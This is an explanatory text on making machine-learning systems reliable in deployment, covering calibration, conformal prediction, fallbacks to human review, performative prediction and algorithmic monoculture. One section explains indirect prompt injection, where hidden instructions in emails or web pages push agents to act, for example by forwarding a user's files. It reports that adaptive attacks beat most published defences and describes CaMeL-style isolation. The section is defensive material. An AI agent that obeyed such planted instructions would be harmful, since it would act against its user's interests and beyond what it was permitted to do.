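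In practice, the trade-off for photographs remains large. Bunzel found that robust models were on average 4 to 14 points less accurate on unaltered images than ordinary models with the same architecture, depending on the test. The published scores came from models trained in different ways, so the comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of robust training. The gap between the best robust and ordinary models has narrowed over time. On ImageNet, the average robust model from 2019 scored 62.6% on unaltered images, and the average one from 2024 scored 77.4%. Of the 30 robust ImageNet models on the leaderboard, 29 used no extra training data, so they provide almost no evidence on how much of the remaining gap extra data would close.

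Removing a shortcut also lowers accuracy wherever the shortcut works. In the example of the two invented hospitals, accuracy falls from 95% to 92% when the model relies on the tissue instead of the hospital's traces. More slides from the same two hospitals would leave the shortcut just as useful, but slides from hospitals with a different mix of patients would remove its advantage. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) reported this kind of loss in two models that answer questions about images. As the share of training images with misleading cues rose, the models became more accurate on such images, including ones with new kinds of cues, and less accurate on ordinary images.

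SPECTRA avoided most of this loss of accuracy. One simple measure of accuracy, averaged over PathoROB's three datasets, changed by at most half a percentage point in each of the seven models. The stain and scanner have no bearing on whether tissue is malignant, so a model that ignores them loses only a shortcut. Adversarial training, by contrast, teaches a model not to rely on faint patterns across many pixels, which may be real evidence of what a photograph shows.

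Whether the trade is worth making depends on how often attacks occur and how much harm they do. In the ImageNet results, replacing the best ordinary model with the most robust one lowers accuracy by 12.2 percentage points on unaltered images and raises it by 62.1 points on attacked ones, assuming the ordinary model gets every attacked image wrong. Total errors therefore fall only if more than about 16% of inputs are attacks. If an error under attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary error, the threshold drops to about 2%. Attacks on a photo-sorting app will hardly ever be that common. Attacks on a filter that blocks illegal images might be, because the people it is meant to stop have a strong incentive to keep trying.

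## Making decisions safely under uncertainty

Training reduces a model's mistakes but doesn't remove them, and a system has to act without knowing which of its answers are wrong. It can, however, estimate how likely each answer is to be wrong and take that into account. Suppose a hospital program estimates the probability p that a patient has a serious infection. Keeping a healthy patient in overnight costs 1 unit, and sending an infected one home costs 9. Keeping the patient in is better on average when 9p is more than 1 − p, which means when p is above 10%. In general,

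threshold = cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

This rule depends on p being accurate. If the program estimates a 5% risk for a group of patients whose true risk is 15%, it will send all of them home.

### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often things happen, so that about 20% of the patients given a 20% risk turn out to be ill. A model can rank patients correctly by risk without being calibrated. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (Eniolade, 2026) describes a model that ranks patients almost perfectly yet gives a 65% risk to people whose true rate is near 20%.

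The usual measure sorts predictions into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%:

calibration error = sum over bins of (share of cases in the bin) × |average prediction − actual frequency|

A program might give 100 patients a 20% risk of illness and another 100 an 80% risk, when 30 of the first group and 70 of the second are ill. Each group's prediction is off by 10 percentage points, so the calibration error is 0.10. Checking only the total would miss this error, because the program predicted 100 ill patients and there were 100. A low calibration error isn't enough by itself either, because a program that gives every patient the hospital's average risk is well calibrated but doesn't help in choosing whom to treat.

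Developers can often correct a model's probabilities without retraining it, by fitting an adjustment to fresh cases. Platt scaling passes the model's scores through an S-shaped curve, and isotonic regression passes them through a step function that never decreases. Eniolade tried both on five models for kidney disease. Isotonic regression cut one model's calibration error from 0.345 to 0.022, but Platt scaling raised another's from 0.031 to 0.307, so developers have to check the adjustment on further data. Eniolade also tested the best-calibrated version of each model, which for four of them was an adjusted one, on records from a second hospital. The calibration errors of all five rose to between 0.68 and 0.76. This test was deliberately extreme, with 97 patients, a much lower rate of disease and seven of the 24 inputs missing. It is little guide to the size of the problem in an ordinary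 move between hospitals, but it shows that an adjustment fitted to one population can be useless in another.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a list of possible answers, long enough to contain the right one at a chosen rate. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, set out the most widely used version, which works with any model:

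1. Set aside n cases that the model didn't train on, say 999 patients with known diagnoses.
2. Give each case a score of 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the true diagnosis. A high score means a bad mistake.
3. Sort the scores from low to high and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the error rate allowed. With 999 patients and α = 10%, this is the 900th score.
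4. For a new patient, list every diagnosis whose score would be no higher than that.

If the 900th score is 0.85, the list includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15%. A patient with probabilities of 55% for flu, 30% for pneumonia and 10% for heart failure gets a list with flu and pneumonia. The hospital might let the program act alone when the list has one entry and send longer lists to a doctor.

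The guarantee is

1 − α ≤ P(the list contains the true answer) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

or between 90% and 90.1% here (the upper limit assumes that no scores tie). The reason is simple. If the new patient comes from the same source as the other 999, her score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, and in 900 of them it is no higher than the threshold. The argument doesn't require a good model. A bad one just produces long lists.

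The 90% is an average over possible sets of calibration patients. With about 1,000 of them, a particular threshold typically covers between 88% and 92% of new cases. The 90% is also an average over the people the program serves. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that lists that are always right for 90% of the population and always wrong for a group making up the other 10% still satisfy the guarantee. The standard remedy is to calculate a separate threshold for each group or diagnosis, which requires enough calibration cases in every one.

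### When the guarantee fails

The proof assumes that the new case is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that shuffling them together would not change the probabilities. Distribution shift breaks this assumption. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) proves that the loss of coverage is at most a weighted average of how much the pattern of the model's errors would change if the new case swapped places with each old one. The bound is reassuring for small shifts, but a hospital can't calculate it without knowing how its patients differ from the calibration sample.

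In practice, the loss of coverage can range from trivial to severe. Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, calibrated models for eight supply-chain tasks on data from February to July 2020 and tested them on data from the months that followed. Although all eight tasks went through the same pandemic, coverage fell by 0.1 percentage points in one and by 77.1 in another, from a target of 90%. How much a model relied on its most important input partly predicted the loss. In the three tasks where that input had less than 30% of the total importance, coverage fell by 8.5 to 11.3 points. In the five where it had more than 40%, coverage fell by over 70 points in three, by 18.5 in one and by almost nothing in one. The pattern was much weaker in neural networks, so heavy reliance on one input is a useful warning sign for one family of models, not a general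 test.

An average across sites can also hide failures at particular ones. You, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift*, used 106,488 intensive-care records from 82 hospitals to predict deaths. They set separate thresholds for patients with and without a particular measurement on record, since doctors don't order the same tests for everyone. When they pooled the test hospitals, the separate thresholds brought the worst group's coverage closer to 90% for all three models. When they evaluated each hospital separately, the gain shrank for all three and became a small loss for one. Part of the reason is that errors cancel when hospitals are pooled. For example, coverage of 97% at one hospital and 83% at another of the same size averages to 90%. A hospital should therefore ask a supplier for coverage at individual sites.

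The usual remedy for lost coverage is local data. In a test of models that predict deaths from sepsis, *Evaluating Conformal Reliability of Pathway-Level Transcriptomic Signatures Under Cross-Cohort Shift* (2026) found that several fell well short of 90% coverage at new hospitals, and that calibrating with those hospitals' own outcomes brought coverage back near the target. If only the mix of diagnoses has changed, and past records show the new mix, *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) recommends reweighting the old calibration cases to match. Both remedies take time. A new hospital has no outcomes to calibrate with on its first day, when its staff know least about how the tool will behave.

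### Unfamiliar inputs

Novelty detection tries to find the inputs for which no such estimate is reliable. A detector gives each input an anomaly score, such as its distance from the nearest training cases, and rejects inputs above a threshold. The checks a sensor runs on itself are a special case. Choosing a good score is difficult. In 2019 Nalisnick and colleagues trained models on small photographs of animals and vehicles to estimate how probable an image was. The models assigned higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers than to the photographs they had been trained on.

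As with alarms for bad visibility, most alarms are false when the event is rare, and novel inputs can be much rarer than fog. Suppose that 1 input in 10,000 is novel, and that a detector catches 95% of novel inputs and raises a false alarm on 1% of familiar ones. Out of a million inputs:

| | Inputs | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Novel | 100 | 95 |
| Familiar | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,094 |

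Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms (0.94%) are correct. For half of them to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,500. A second detector with the same error rates would help if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. Requiring both to agree would then catch 90 novel inputs with 100 false alarms, so nearly half the alarms would be correct. But two detectors trained on the same data will often be wrong about the same inputs.

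Whether 0.94% is too low depends on what response the alarm triggers. There are about 106 alarms for each real novelty, so responding to all of them is worthwhile if the harm avoided outweighs the burden of 106 responses. A car can respond to every alarm if it only slows down slightly for two seconds, but a hospital can't call a consultant each time.

A correct alarm may also be unnecessary, because a model can handle some unfamiliar inputs well. In Lee's study, the standard tests for shift raised an alarm in all eight tasks, and the size of the signal had almost no relation to the loss of coverage. Dietterich notes that change is easier to detect in a stream of inputs than in a single input, but the system then has to wait for enough inputs to accumulate. That delay is acceptable for monitoring drift across a deployment, but not for a car that has to respond to the object in front of it.

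### Choosing by the worst outcomes

Once a system has probabilities, it still needs a rule for choosing. The usual rule is to minimise the average cost. Suppose one action always costs 10, and another costs 5 in 99% of cases and 400 in 1%. The second has the lower average:

0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 400 = 8.95

A common measure of tail risk, conditional value at risk (CVaR), is the average over the worst cases only. The worst 5% for the second action consist of the 1% that cost 400 and another 4% that cost 5:

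(0.01 × 400 + 0.04 × 5) ÷ 0.05 = 84

By this measure the first action is much better, at 10 against 84. The choice of 5% isn't critical here, because the first action is better for any share of worst cases up to 79%.

Tail risk is a better guide than the average when the people harmed can't be compensated, or when bad outcomes tend to happen together. If a company makes a million independent decisions of this kind, choosing the option with the lower average cost would reduce the total cost from 10 million to about 8.95 million. But 10,000 people would each bear a cost of 400, and the savings would go to the others.

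There is another reason to use it, which concerns errors in the model itself. Dietterich describes a proof by Chow and colleagues that minimising the average over the worst share α of cases is the same as minimising the ordinary average against an opponent who can distort the probabilities, by a total factor of up to 1/α over a sequence of steps. With α at 5%, the factor is 20. In the example, the opponent would raise the chance of the bad outcome from 1% to 20%, and the average would become

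0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 400 = 84

which is the same figure as before. So a planner who uses the worst 5% has protected the system against underestimating a known danger by a factor of 20. The protection doesn't extend to dangers missing from the model, because 20 times zero is still zero.

This kind of caution leads to somewhat worse results in ordinary cases. In one of Dietterich's examples, where higher outcomes are better, choosing a plan for its worst tenth of outcomes raised the average of that tenth from 3.06 to 3.94 but made the best outcomes considerably worse.

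### Planning for several models of the world

Sometimes designers have several models of the world and can't tell which is right. Robust planning applies the idea behind distributionally robust optimisation to actions. It judges each action by its average loss under the model where that action does worst, and picks the action with the lowest such loss.

For the same two actions, suppose that three flood models put the chance of the second action costing 400 at 0.5%, 1% and 3%. Its average cost is then 7.0, 9.0 or 16.9. The worst of these is above the first action's 10, so the robust choice is the first action, even though the second has a lower average cost under two of the three models. That seems reasonable if the designers take the 3% model seriously.

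The example changes if there is a third option, cancelling the trip, which always costs 50, and a fourth model in which even the first action has a 15% chance of costing 400. The first action costs 68.5 on average under that model, so the robust planner cancels every trip. If the designers gave the fourth model a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right, the first action would cost about 10.1 on average, but cancelling would still cost 50 each time. Robust planning has become too cautious when the choice depends on a model that nobody believes. A simple test is to remove the most extreme model and see whether the action changes.

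A planner that sets every uncertain quantity to its worst value at once prepares for a case that may be extremely unlikely. Suppose there are ten such quantities, including the depth of the water and the grip of the tyres, and each has a 5% chance of being that bad. If they are independent, the chance that all ten are is about 1 in 10 trillion. Dietterich avoids this problem by imagining an opponent with a budget that limits how much it can worsen conditions. Planning for an opponent that can worsen any three of the ten quantities covers all but about 1 case in 1,000. In a storm, the quantities get worse together, so the budget should be larger. Dietterich suggests solving the problem for a range of budgets and plotting the performance lost at each level of protection, so that the people responsible can choose the level themselves instead of accepting one set by the software.

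### Abstaining and handing over

When every action looks bad, the system can abstain and defer to a person. This makes sense when the expected loss from acting is higher than the expected loss from a review, including the reviewer's own mistakes. Suppose an error is a loss of 100, a review is a loss of 5, and reviewers are wrong 4% of the time. The expected loss from a review is then 5 + 0.04 × 100 = 9, so the system should act alone only when its chance of error is below 9%.

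Letting a model abstain when it is uncertain can catch many errors on data that differ from its training data. *Reliable machine learning models in genomic medicine using conformal prediction* reports that a standard model misclassified 129 of 789 lymphoma samples from an outside source. The conformal version marked 112 of those 129 as uncertain, for an expert to examine. A laboratory would also have to count the correct results that such a model sends for review.

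That workload tends to rise when conditions get worse. *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift* describes a program that decided 32% of cases by itself on familiar images but only 12% on images from other devices. At a clinic with 1,000 cases a week, specialists would have to review about 880 cases instead of 680. The program's accuracy on the cases it kept also fell, from 98% to 93%, so handing over more cases did not fully make up for the unfamiliar images.

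A model that abstains more often after its data shifts can still be wrong about most of the cases it accepts. *The dashboard says “perfect”* tested network intrusion detectors on data from another year. One model, which should have abstained on about 10% of cases, abstained on 84% after the shift and classified 98% of the rest correctly. With the two years reversed, the same kind of model abstained on 54% and classified only about 42% of the rest correctly. In both tests, the jump in abstentions was a clear warning that an operator could see without knowing the correct answers. But an operator who trusted the accepted cases would have been badly misled in the second test.

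### The San Francisco power cut

A system that defers to people also needs someone free to answer. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the local utility's customers there, according to Fortune (2025). Many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a spike in requests created a backlog that added to congestion. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) describes cars stuck at intersections with their hazard lights on.

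Waymo (2026) gave California's utilities regulator a fuller timeline. Signals began to fail at about noon, and the company saw no notable problems until about 5 pm, when requests rose well above normal. It suspended rides at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96% of those stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. The count includes stops in ordinary traffic that had nothing to do with dark signals.

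An invented example shows how such a backlog can form. Suppose 800 cars each send one request an hour on a normal day, each request takes a person half a minute to answer, and 70 people are on duty. They can answer 140 requests a minute and receive about 13. Then the traffic lights fail, and each car reaches a dark signal after every two minutes of driving and asks for confirmation. Without delays, the cars would send 400 requests a minute, so the queue grows until each car spends almost four minutes at every signal. This happens even though nobody has made a mistake and each car is following the same rules as on a normal day.

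The harm fell mostly on other people. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that a disabled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and another blocked a fire engine on its way to a burning building. Hours before Waymo's 5 pm surge, firefighters arriving at the substation had to move a car out of the way. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent most of one 53-minute call on hold. The agency found 42 separate reports of incidents with driverless cars, compared with six the previous Saturday. Most of the 42 came after Waymo had suspended rides. The agency says its records can't fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut.

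Stopping to request confirmation was a reasonable rule for one car that could get a quick answer. Waymo said that it had set up the confirmations in its early days and was now adapting them to the size of its fleet. It has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests and a way to mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there make fewer requests. This keeps the cars moving but removes checks, some of which may have prevented crashes. The alternative is for a car to pull over out of traffic if its request isn't answered within a time limit. This is still cautious, but the passenger loses the ride, and on a crowded street there may be nowhere to pull over.

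KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reported that Waymo told a hearing in March 2026 that it had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars. It had retrieved 62 stalled cars by hand during the blackout. A state law requires that, from July 2026, emergency crews can reach a person on the company's phone line within 30 seconds. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reported that the mayor asked that month for statewide rules on emergencies and major events, after Waymo cars were caught in gridlock again on the Fourth of July. A fix designed for dark traffic signals may not help with crowds.

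By November the company was using a much cruder fallback. *Monday Morning Headlines* (Barmann, 2026) reported that after its cars had jammed flooded streets, the company closed its whole San Francisco service before the next storms arrived. Closing the service keeps its cars from blocking ambulances, but people who depend on it lose it in bad weather, when walking and waiting for a bus are hardest.

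### How well people take over

Even if enough people are available and they respond at once, they may do badly, because they have to understand a situation that the system has just failed to handle. In 2017 Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 people in a driving simulator to take back control from an automated car on a motorway, without any emergency. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, during which a car at 70 mph travels between about 60 and 800 metres. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues reviewed 129 studies and found an average of about 2.7 seconds, with slower responses from people who were holding a phone or looking away from the road.

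Merat and colleagues found in 2014 that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after taking back the wheel. These drivers knew that they were in an experiment and might be asked to take over. A driver whose car has driven itself without trouble for six months has less reason to watch the road. In 2018 one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Federal investigators found that its sensors had first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, while the safety driver, whose only job was to supervise, was looking at a phone.

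An AI system's wrong answers can mislead the people checking them, even when those people have time to think. In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced were correct 82% and 46% of the time in the same two cases. The participants could see the images either way, so the wrong suggestions evidently led many of them away from ratings they could have reached alone.

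Much less is known about cases that a program hands over without an answer. *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* found that abstaining made the remaining predictions more reliable on images of the throat and gut, but left the question of how doctors act on deferred cases to later research. Deferral might well work better than a wrong suggestion, since the doctor isn't misled, but it might work worse if doctors also find the deferred cases hard.

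On this evidence, a person is a reasonable fallback for decisions that can wait for minutes. If a decision can't wait half a minute, a person is a poor fallback, so the system has to reach a safe state before requesting human help.

### A simple controller in reserve

One way to make decisions safely under uncertainty is to pair a complex controller, which nobody can fully verify, with a simple one that engineers can. The computer scientist Lui Sha described this arrangement, called the Simplex architecture, in 2001. The complex controller normally runs the machine. A monitor continually checks whether the simple controller could still bring the machine to safety from its current state, and switches to the simple controller just before that becomes impossible. Sha's example was the Boeing 777, whose backup flight controls used the older, well-understood rules of the 747.

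For a car, the simple controller might do nothing but brake. At 20 metres per second (45 mph), with half a second's delay and braking at 6 metres per second every second, the car needs

20 × 0.5 + 20² ÷ (2 × 6) = 43 metres

to stop. If the monitor runs ten times a second, the car travels 2 metres between checks, so the monitor has to switch when the gap to an obstacle falls to about 45 metres. Engineers can prove that the car won't hit a stationary obstacle, whatever the neural network that normally drives it does.

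The proof holds only if its assumptions do. It assumes that the sensors detect the obstacle, so it would not have helped with the white trailers that Tesla's software missed. It also assumes good brakes and a dry road. If a wet road halves the braking force, the car needs 77 metres to stop, and a monitor that always allows for this will brake hard in dry weather for obstacles the car could easily have avoided. Finally, the proof assumes that the car has a safe state to reach. A stationary car won't drive into anything, but in San Francisco it could be blocking an ambulance.

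### Limits on what an agent may do

Operators can limit the damage a language-model agent does when it answers email or handles refunds, even though no formula gives them a safe margin as one does for a car's stopping distance. They can restrict what the agent can do with ordinary software that the model can't change. An agent that may refund up to $50 per customer and $1,000 a day can lose at most $1,000 a day in refunds, however badly the model goes wrong. Similar limits let an agent draft messages but not send them, or move files to a bin for 30 days but not delete them permanently.

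Human approval works best when it is reserved for a few irreversible steps. If an agent requests 200 approvals a day, the person will soon grant them without reading, for the same reasons that drivers stop watching the road. Limits reduce an agent's usefulness. A $50 cap sends every larger refund to staff, so operators have to consider the number of such cases when they set the caps.

### Instructions hidden in text

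These limits matter most when an agent reads text from strangers. A web page, email or shared document may contain instructions aimed at the agent, placed where the user is unlikely to notice them. This is called indirect prompt injection. A language model receives the user's request and the stranger's text in one stream, and has no fully reliable way to distinguish instructions it should follow from text it should only read.

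Some defences try to make the model better at telling its user's instructions apart from instructions in outside text. Developers train the model to give priority to its user, mark outside text with special labels, or run a second model that looks for suspicious passages. These defences lower the success rate of casual attacks, but they are weaker against a persistent attacker, who can keep trying until something works. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues from several AI companies and universities tested 12 published defences using attacks adapted to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original tests of most had found attack success rates near zero. Newer models may well do better, but tests against a fixed set of old attacks are not enough to show it.

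Other designs accept that the model may be fooled, and arrange things so that it doesn't matter much. Suppose a user asks an agent to put the meeting described in an email into the calendar. The work can go as follows:

1. A planning model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program: read the email, extract the date and place, create an entry.
2. A separate reading model, which has no access to any tools, reads the email and fills in the date and place.
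3. Ordinary software runs the program. It keeps a record of which values came from the email, and applies rules about where such values may go.

If the email contains an instruction to forward the user's files, the files aren't forwarded, because the plan has no step for sending files and the model that reads the email can't add one. In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues built a system like this, called CaMeL. It completed 77% of a standard set of agent tasks with provable security, compared with 84% for the same agent without protection.

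The guarantee covers the agent's actions but not the truth of what it reads. A dishonest email can still put the wrong date in the calendar or mislead a user who asks for a summary. The design also works poorly for open-ended requests such as "do whatever this email asks", because the plan depends on a stranger's text and no one can set it in advance.

Meta proposed in 2025 that an AI agent working without supervision should have at most two of three abilities in any session: reading untrusted text, seeing private data, and changing things or communicating with the outside. An agent that reads strangers' emails and the user's files could then draft a reply but would need a person to send it. The rule is crude but easy to check, and a company can apply it without knowing anything about the model. However, it rules out much of what people want from an unsupervised assistant, and each exception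 makes safety depend partly on the model recognising instructions it should ignore.

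## When many people depend on the same system

In the San Francisco power cut, a rule that was sensible for one car failed when a fleet followed it. A system that is robust in each case can also fail a population in other ways. Its predictions can change the data it later receives, people can learn to produce the inputs it rewards, and many institutions that rely on it can fail on the same day.

### Predictions that change later data

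A prediction can affect the outcome it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls such predictions performative and describes a bank that charges a high interest rate to customers it expects to default. The higher rate makes them more likely to default, so the forecast helps to bring about what it predicts. A performative prediction can also make itself wrong. If a navigation app predicts that a road will be empty, drivers switch to it and fill it.

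Ordinary training assumes that the data come from a fixed distribution. Here the distribution D(θ) depends on which model θ is in use, and there are two ways for a model to be best:

stable: θ_S minimises, over θ, the average loss on data from D(θ_S)

optimal: θ_O minimises, over θ, the average loss on data from D(θ)

A stable model is the best one for the data that its own use produces, so retraining on those data returns the same model. An optimal model has the lowest loss when each model is measured on the data that its own use produces.

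Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, and their formulas also apply to a hypothetical bank. Suppose that 70% of one group of borrowers and 30% of another would miss a payment if everyone paid the same interest. The bank charges higher interest to people it expects to miss payments. As a result, for each percentage point that its prediction for a group is above or below 50%, the share of that group who miss a payment rises or falls by 0.2 points.

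| Model | Predicted rates | Actual rates |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores its own effect | 70% and 30% | 74% and 26% |
| Stable | 75% and 25% | 75% and 25% |
| Optimal | 83% and 17% | 77% and 23% |

The optimal model has the lowest average squared error of the three, even though its predictions are off by more than six points. It exaggerates the difference between the groups, which pushes them further apart, and outcomes are easier to predict when their probabilities are far from 50%. As a result, the riskier group misses more payments. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) call this steering, as opposed to learning, in their survey of the field, *Performative Prediction*. A robustness target that only limits prediction error after release could therefore reward a company for steering its customers.

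Retraining leads to the stable model in this example. The first model predicts 70% for the riskier group and the bank observes 74%. The next predicts 74% and the bank observes 74.8%, and the gap to 75% keeps shrinking by a factor of five. Perdomo and colleagues prove that, for suitably smooth and curved losses, retraining converges in this way if

ε < γ ÷ β

where ε is how far the data move when the model changes a little, γ is how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and β is how strongly the slope of the loss responds to a change in the data. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle. It may also settle on a poor model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data they produce never contradict them, even when a better model exists.

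Many real systems have a strong influence on their data. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies a platform that predicts how long people will watch each video and gives the most prominent places to videos with high predictions. With repeated retraining,

new prediction = (s + b × old prediction) ÷ (1 + d)

Here s is the watch time due to the video's own quality, b is the extra watch time caused by each predicted minute, and d is a penalty on large predictions that the developer chooses. Suppose s is 2 minutes, b is 1.5 and the first prediction is 10 minutes. Without a penalty, the predictions grow to 17, then 27.5, and keep rising. With d = 1, they fall to 8.5, then 7.4, and settle at 4. If every video has this same b, each prediction settles at twice the video's s, so the videos end up ranked by quality. But if b differs between videos, a worse video can outrank a better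 one. For example, a video with s = 1.5 and b = 1.7 would settle at 5, above the first video's 4.

### Feedback in hospitals

Retraining a model can harm patients when its predictions guide treatment. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives an illustrative case involving ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A model trained on past records predicts a 9% chance of survival for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant. The hospital reserves ECMO for patients with at least a 10% chance, so patients like this one no longer get it, and they die. The retrained model then predicts a 0% chance. ECMO may have improved in the meantime, but the hospital has no data that would show it.

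Retraining can also make a successful model worse. Suppose a program flags 100 patients with sepsis, 40 of whom would suffer a dangerous drop in blood pressure without treatment. Staff treat all 100 and prevent 30 of the 40 drops. A model retrained on these records learns that such patients have a 10% risk and stops flagging them. Without treatment, 40 of the next 100 suffer the drop. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* calls this "updating away useful signals".

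Accuracy is a poor guide to either problem. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that reserves radiotherapy for the dying patients a model predicts will live longest, those with slow-growing tumours. Fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital is withholding it from the patients it would help more. They die sooner than before, which fits the model's prediction of short survival and improves its ability to tell the two groups apart. The paper also proves, for a simple setting, that if a model's probabilities are accurate both before and after it is introduced, its introduction has not changed any outcomes, so it is useless for choosing treatments.

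The best remedy is to measure what happens to patients. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend trials that assign the model to some hospitals or wards at random and compare outcomes with those in the rest, though these can take years. They also suggest models that estimate a patient's prospects under each treatment, which in the ECMO case means survival with and without the machine. Such models need good data on why past patients received one treatment and not another. Where a wrong decision does little harm, a company can take the simpler step of making a random 1% of decisions without the model, to keep collecting data the model hasn't affected. The EU's AI Act will require developers to guard against such feedback loops in high-risk systems that keep learning.

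### Gaming and real improvement

People also change their behaviour because they want a particular answer from the system. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) traces the standard model of this, strategic classification, to a 2016 paper by Hardt and colleagues. The developer first chooses a rule f. Each person, whose true features are x, then presents the features x′ that maximise

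benefit from f(x′) − cost of changing x to x′

Suppose a lender approves applicants with a score of at least 60, a loan is worth 10 units to an applicant, and raising the score by a point costs 1 unit. Everyone with a true score above 50 will then reach 60. A lender that foresees this can raise the cutoff to 70, so that it again approves only people with true scores of about 60 or more.

The new rule is accurate, but it burdens honest applicants. An applicant with a true score of 61 must now spend 9 units to get a loan she used to get without spending any. If some applicants must spend 2 units per point, perhaps because they can't afford an adviser, they can add only 5 points. Because the lender corrected for the average applicant's gaming, it rejects those in this group with true scores between 60 and 65, although they qualify, and they become the new worst-off group.

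All this assumes that people raise their scores without changing their ability to repay. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) defines a change as improvement if it alters the outcome the system predicts, and as gaming if it alters only the measurement. For example, an applicant improves by paying off a debt but games the score by borrowing a friend's savings for a day. Some cases are hard to classify, such as the paper's question of whether rewarding punctual employees makes them more productive. The paper proves that rewarding improvement requires solving a problem of cause and effect, so a company can't rely on past correlations alone.

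Real improvement makes the developer's task easier. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) gives a case in which a rule can reach zero error if people improve, but a large error is unavoidable if they game the rule. In an invented example, an employer knows that a job needs a skill level somewhere between 60 and 70, and applicants can add up to 10 points by training. If the employer sets the bar at 70, everyone at 60 or above trains to that level and can do the job. Applicants below 60 can't reach the bar, and their current skill is too low for the job. The employer makes no hiring mistakes, even though it never learns the exact level needed. If applicants can fake the 10 points instead, the employer hires some people who can't do the job.

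When 500 employers share a screening program, an applicant can improve their chances at all of them without extra effort for each one, either by adding a phrase that exploits a flaw in the program or by taking a useful course. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) conclude in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that arguments about applicants' control over their results count both for and against shared systems.

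The most direct remedy is to reward things that are hard to fake and cause the desired outcome. Where nobody knows the causes, a developer can change the decision threshold in small steps and check the errors after each one. *Performative Risk Control* (2025) does this for a credit-scoring system and keeps the risk within a set limit while applicants try to manipulate their results. But if the model is poor, the method may fall back on its safest setting, and a lender could refuse nearly everyone.

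### When institutions fail together

Imagine 1,000 hospitals, each with a different triage program that fails on 1% of days, independently of the others. About 10 hospitals have a failure on an average day and about 20 on the worst day of a typical year. More than 30 would fail on the same day less than once in 10,000 years. If all 1,000 instead use the same program, and it fails everywhere at once on 1% of days, the average is still 10 a day, but every hospital has a failure on the same three or four days a year.

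Each hospital has the same record in both cases, so a target that applies to hospitals one at a time would be met in both or missed in both. But ambulances can go elsewhere when 10 hospitals are in trouble, and not when all of them are.

Failures don't need to coincide perfectly to cause trouble. If each of n hospitals fails on a share p of days, and ρ is the correlation between any two hospitals' failures, the standard deviation of the number that fail on the same day is

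√(n × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ))

This is 3.1 if the hospitals are independent and 10.4 if ρ is just 0.01. Someone comparing two hospitals would hardly notice such a weak correlation, but it more than triples the variation across the country.

Algorithmic monoculture is the reliance of many decision makers on the same algorithm. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that it can lower the quality of decisions even when nothing unusual happens. In the paper's model, two firms hire one candidate each, in random order. Each can use its own recruiter or a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. Under fairly mild conditions, there is always some level of accuracy at which each firm does better by choosing the algorithm, whatever the other does, even though both firms would do better if both kept their recruiters.

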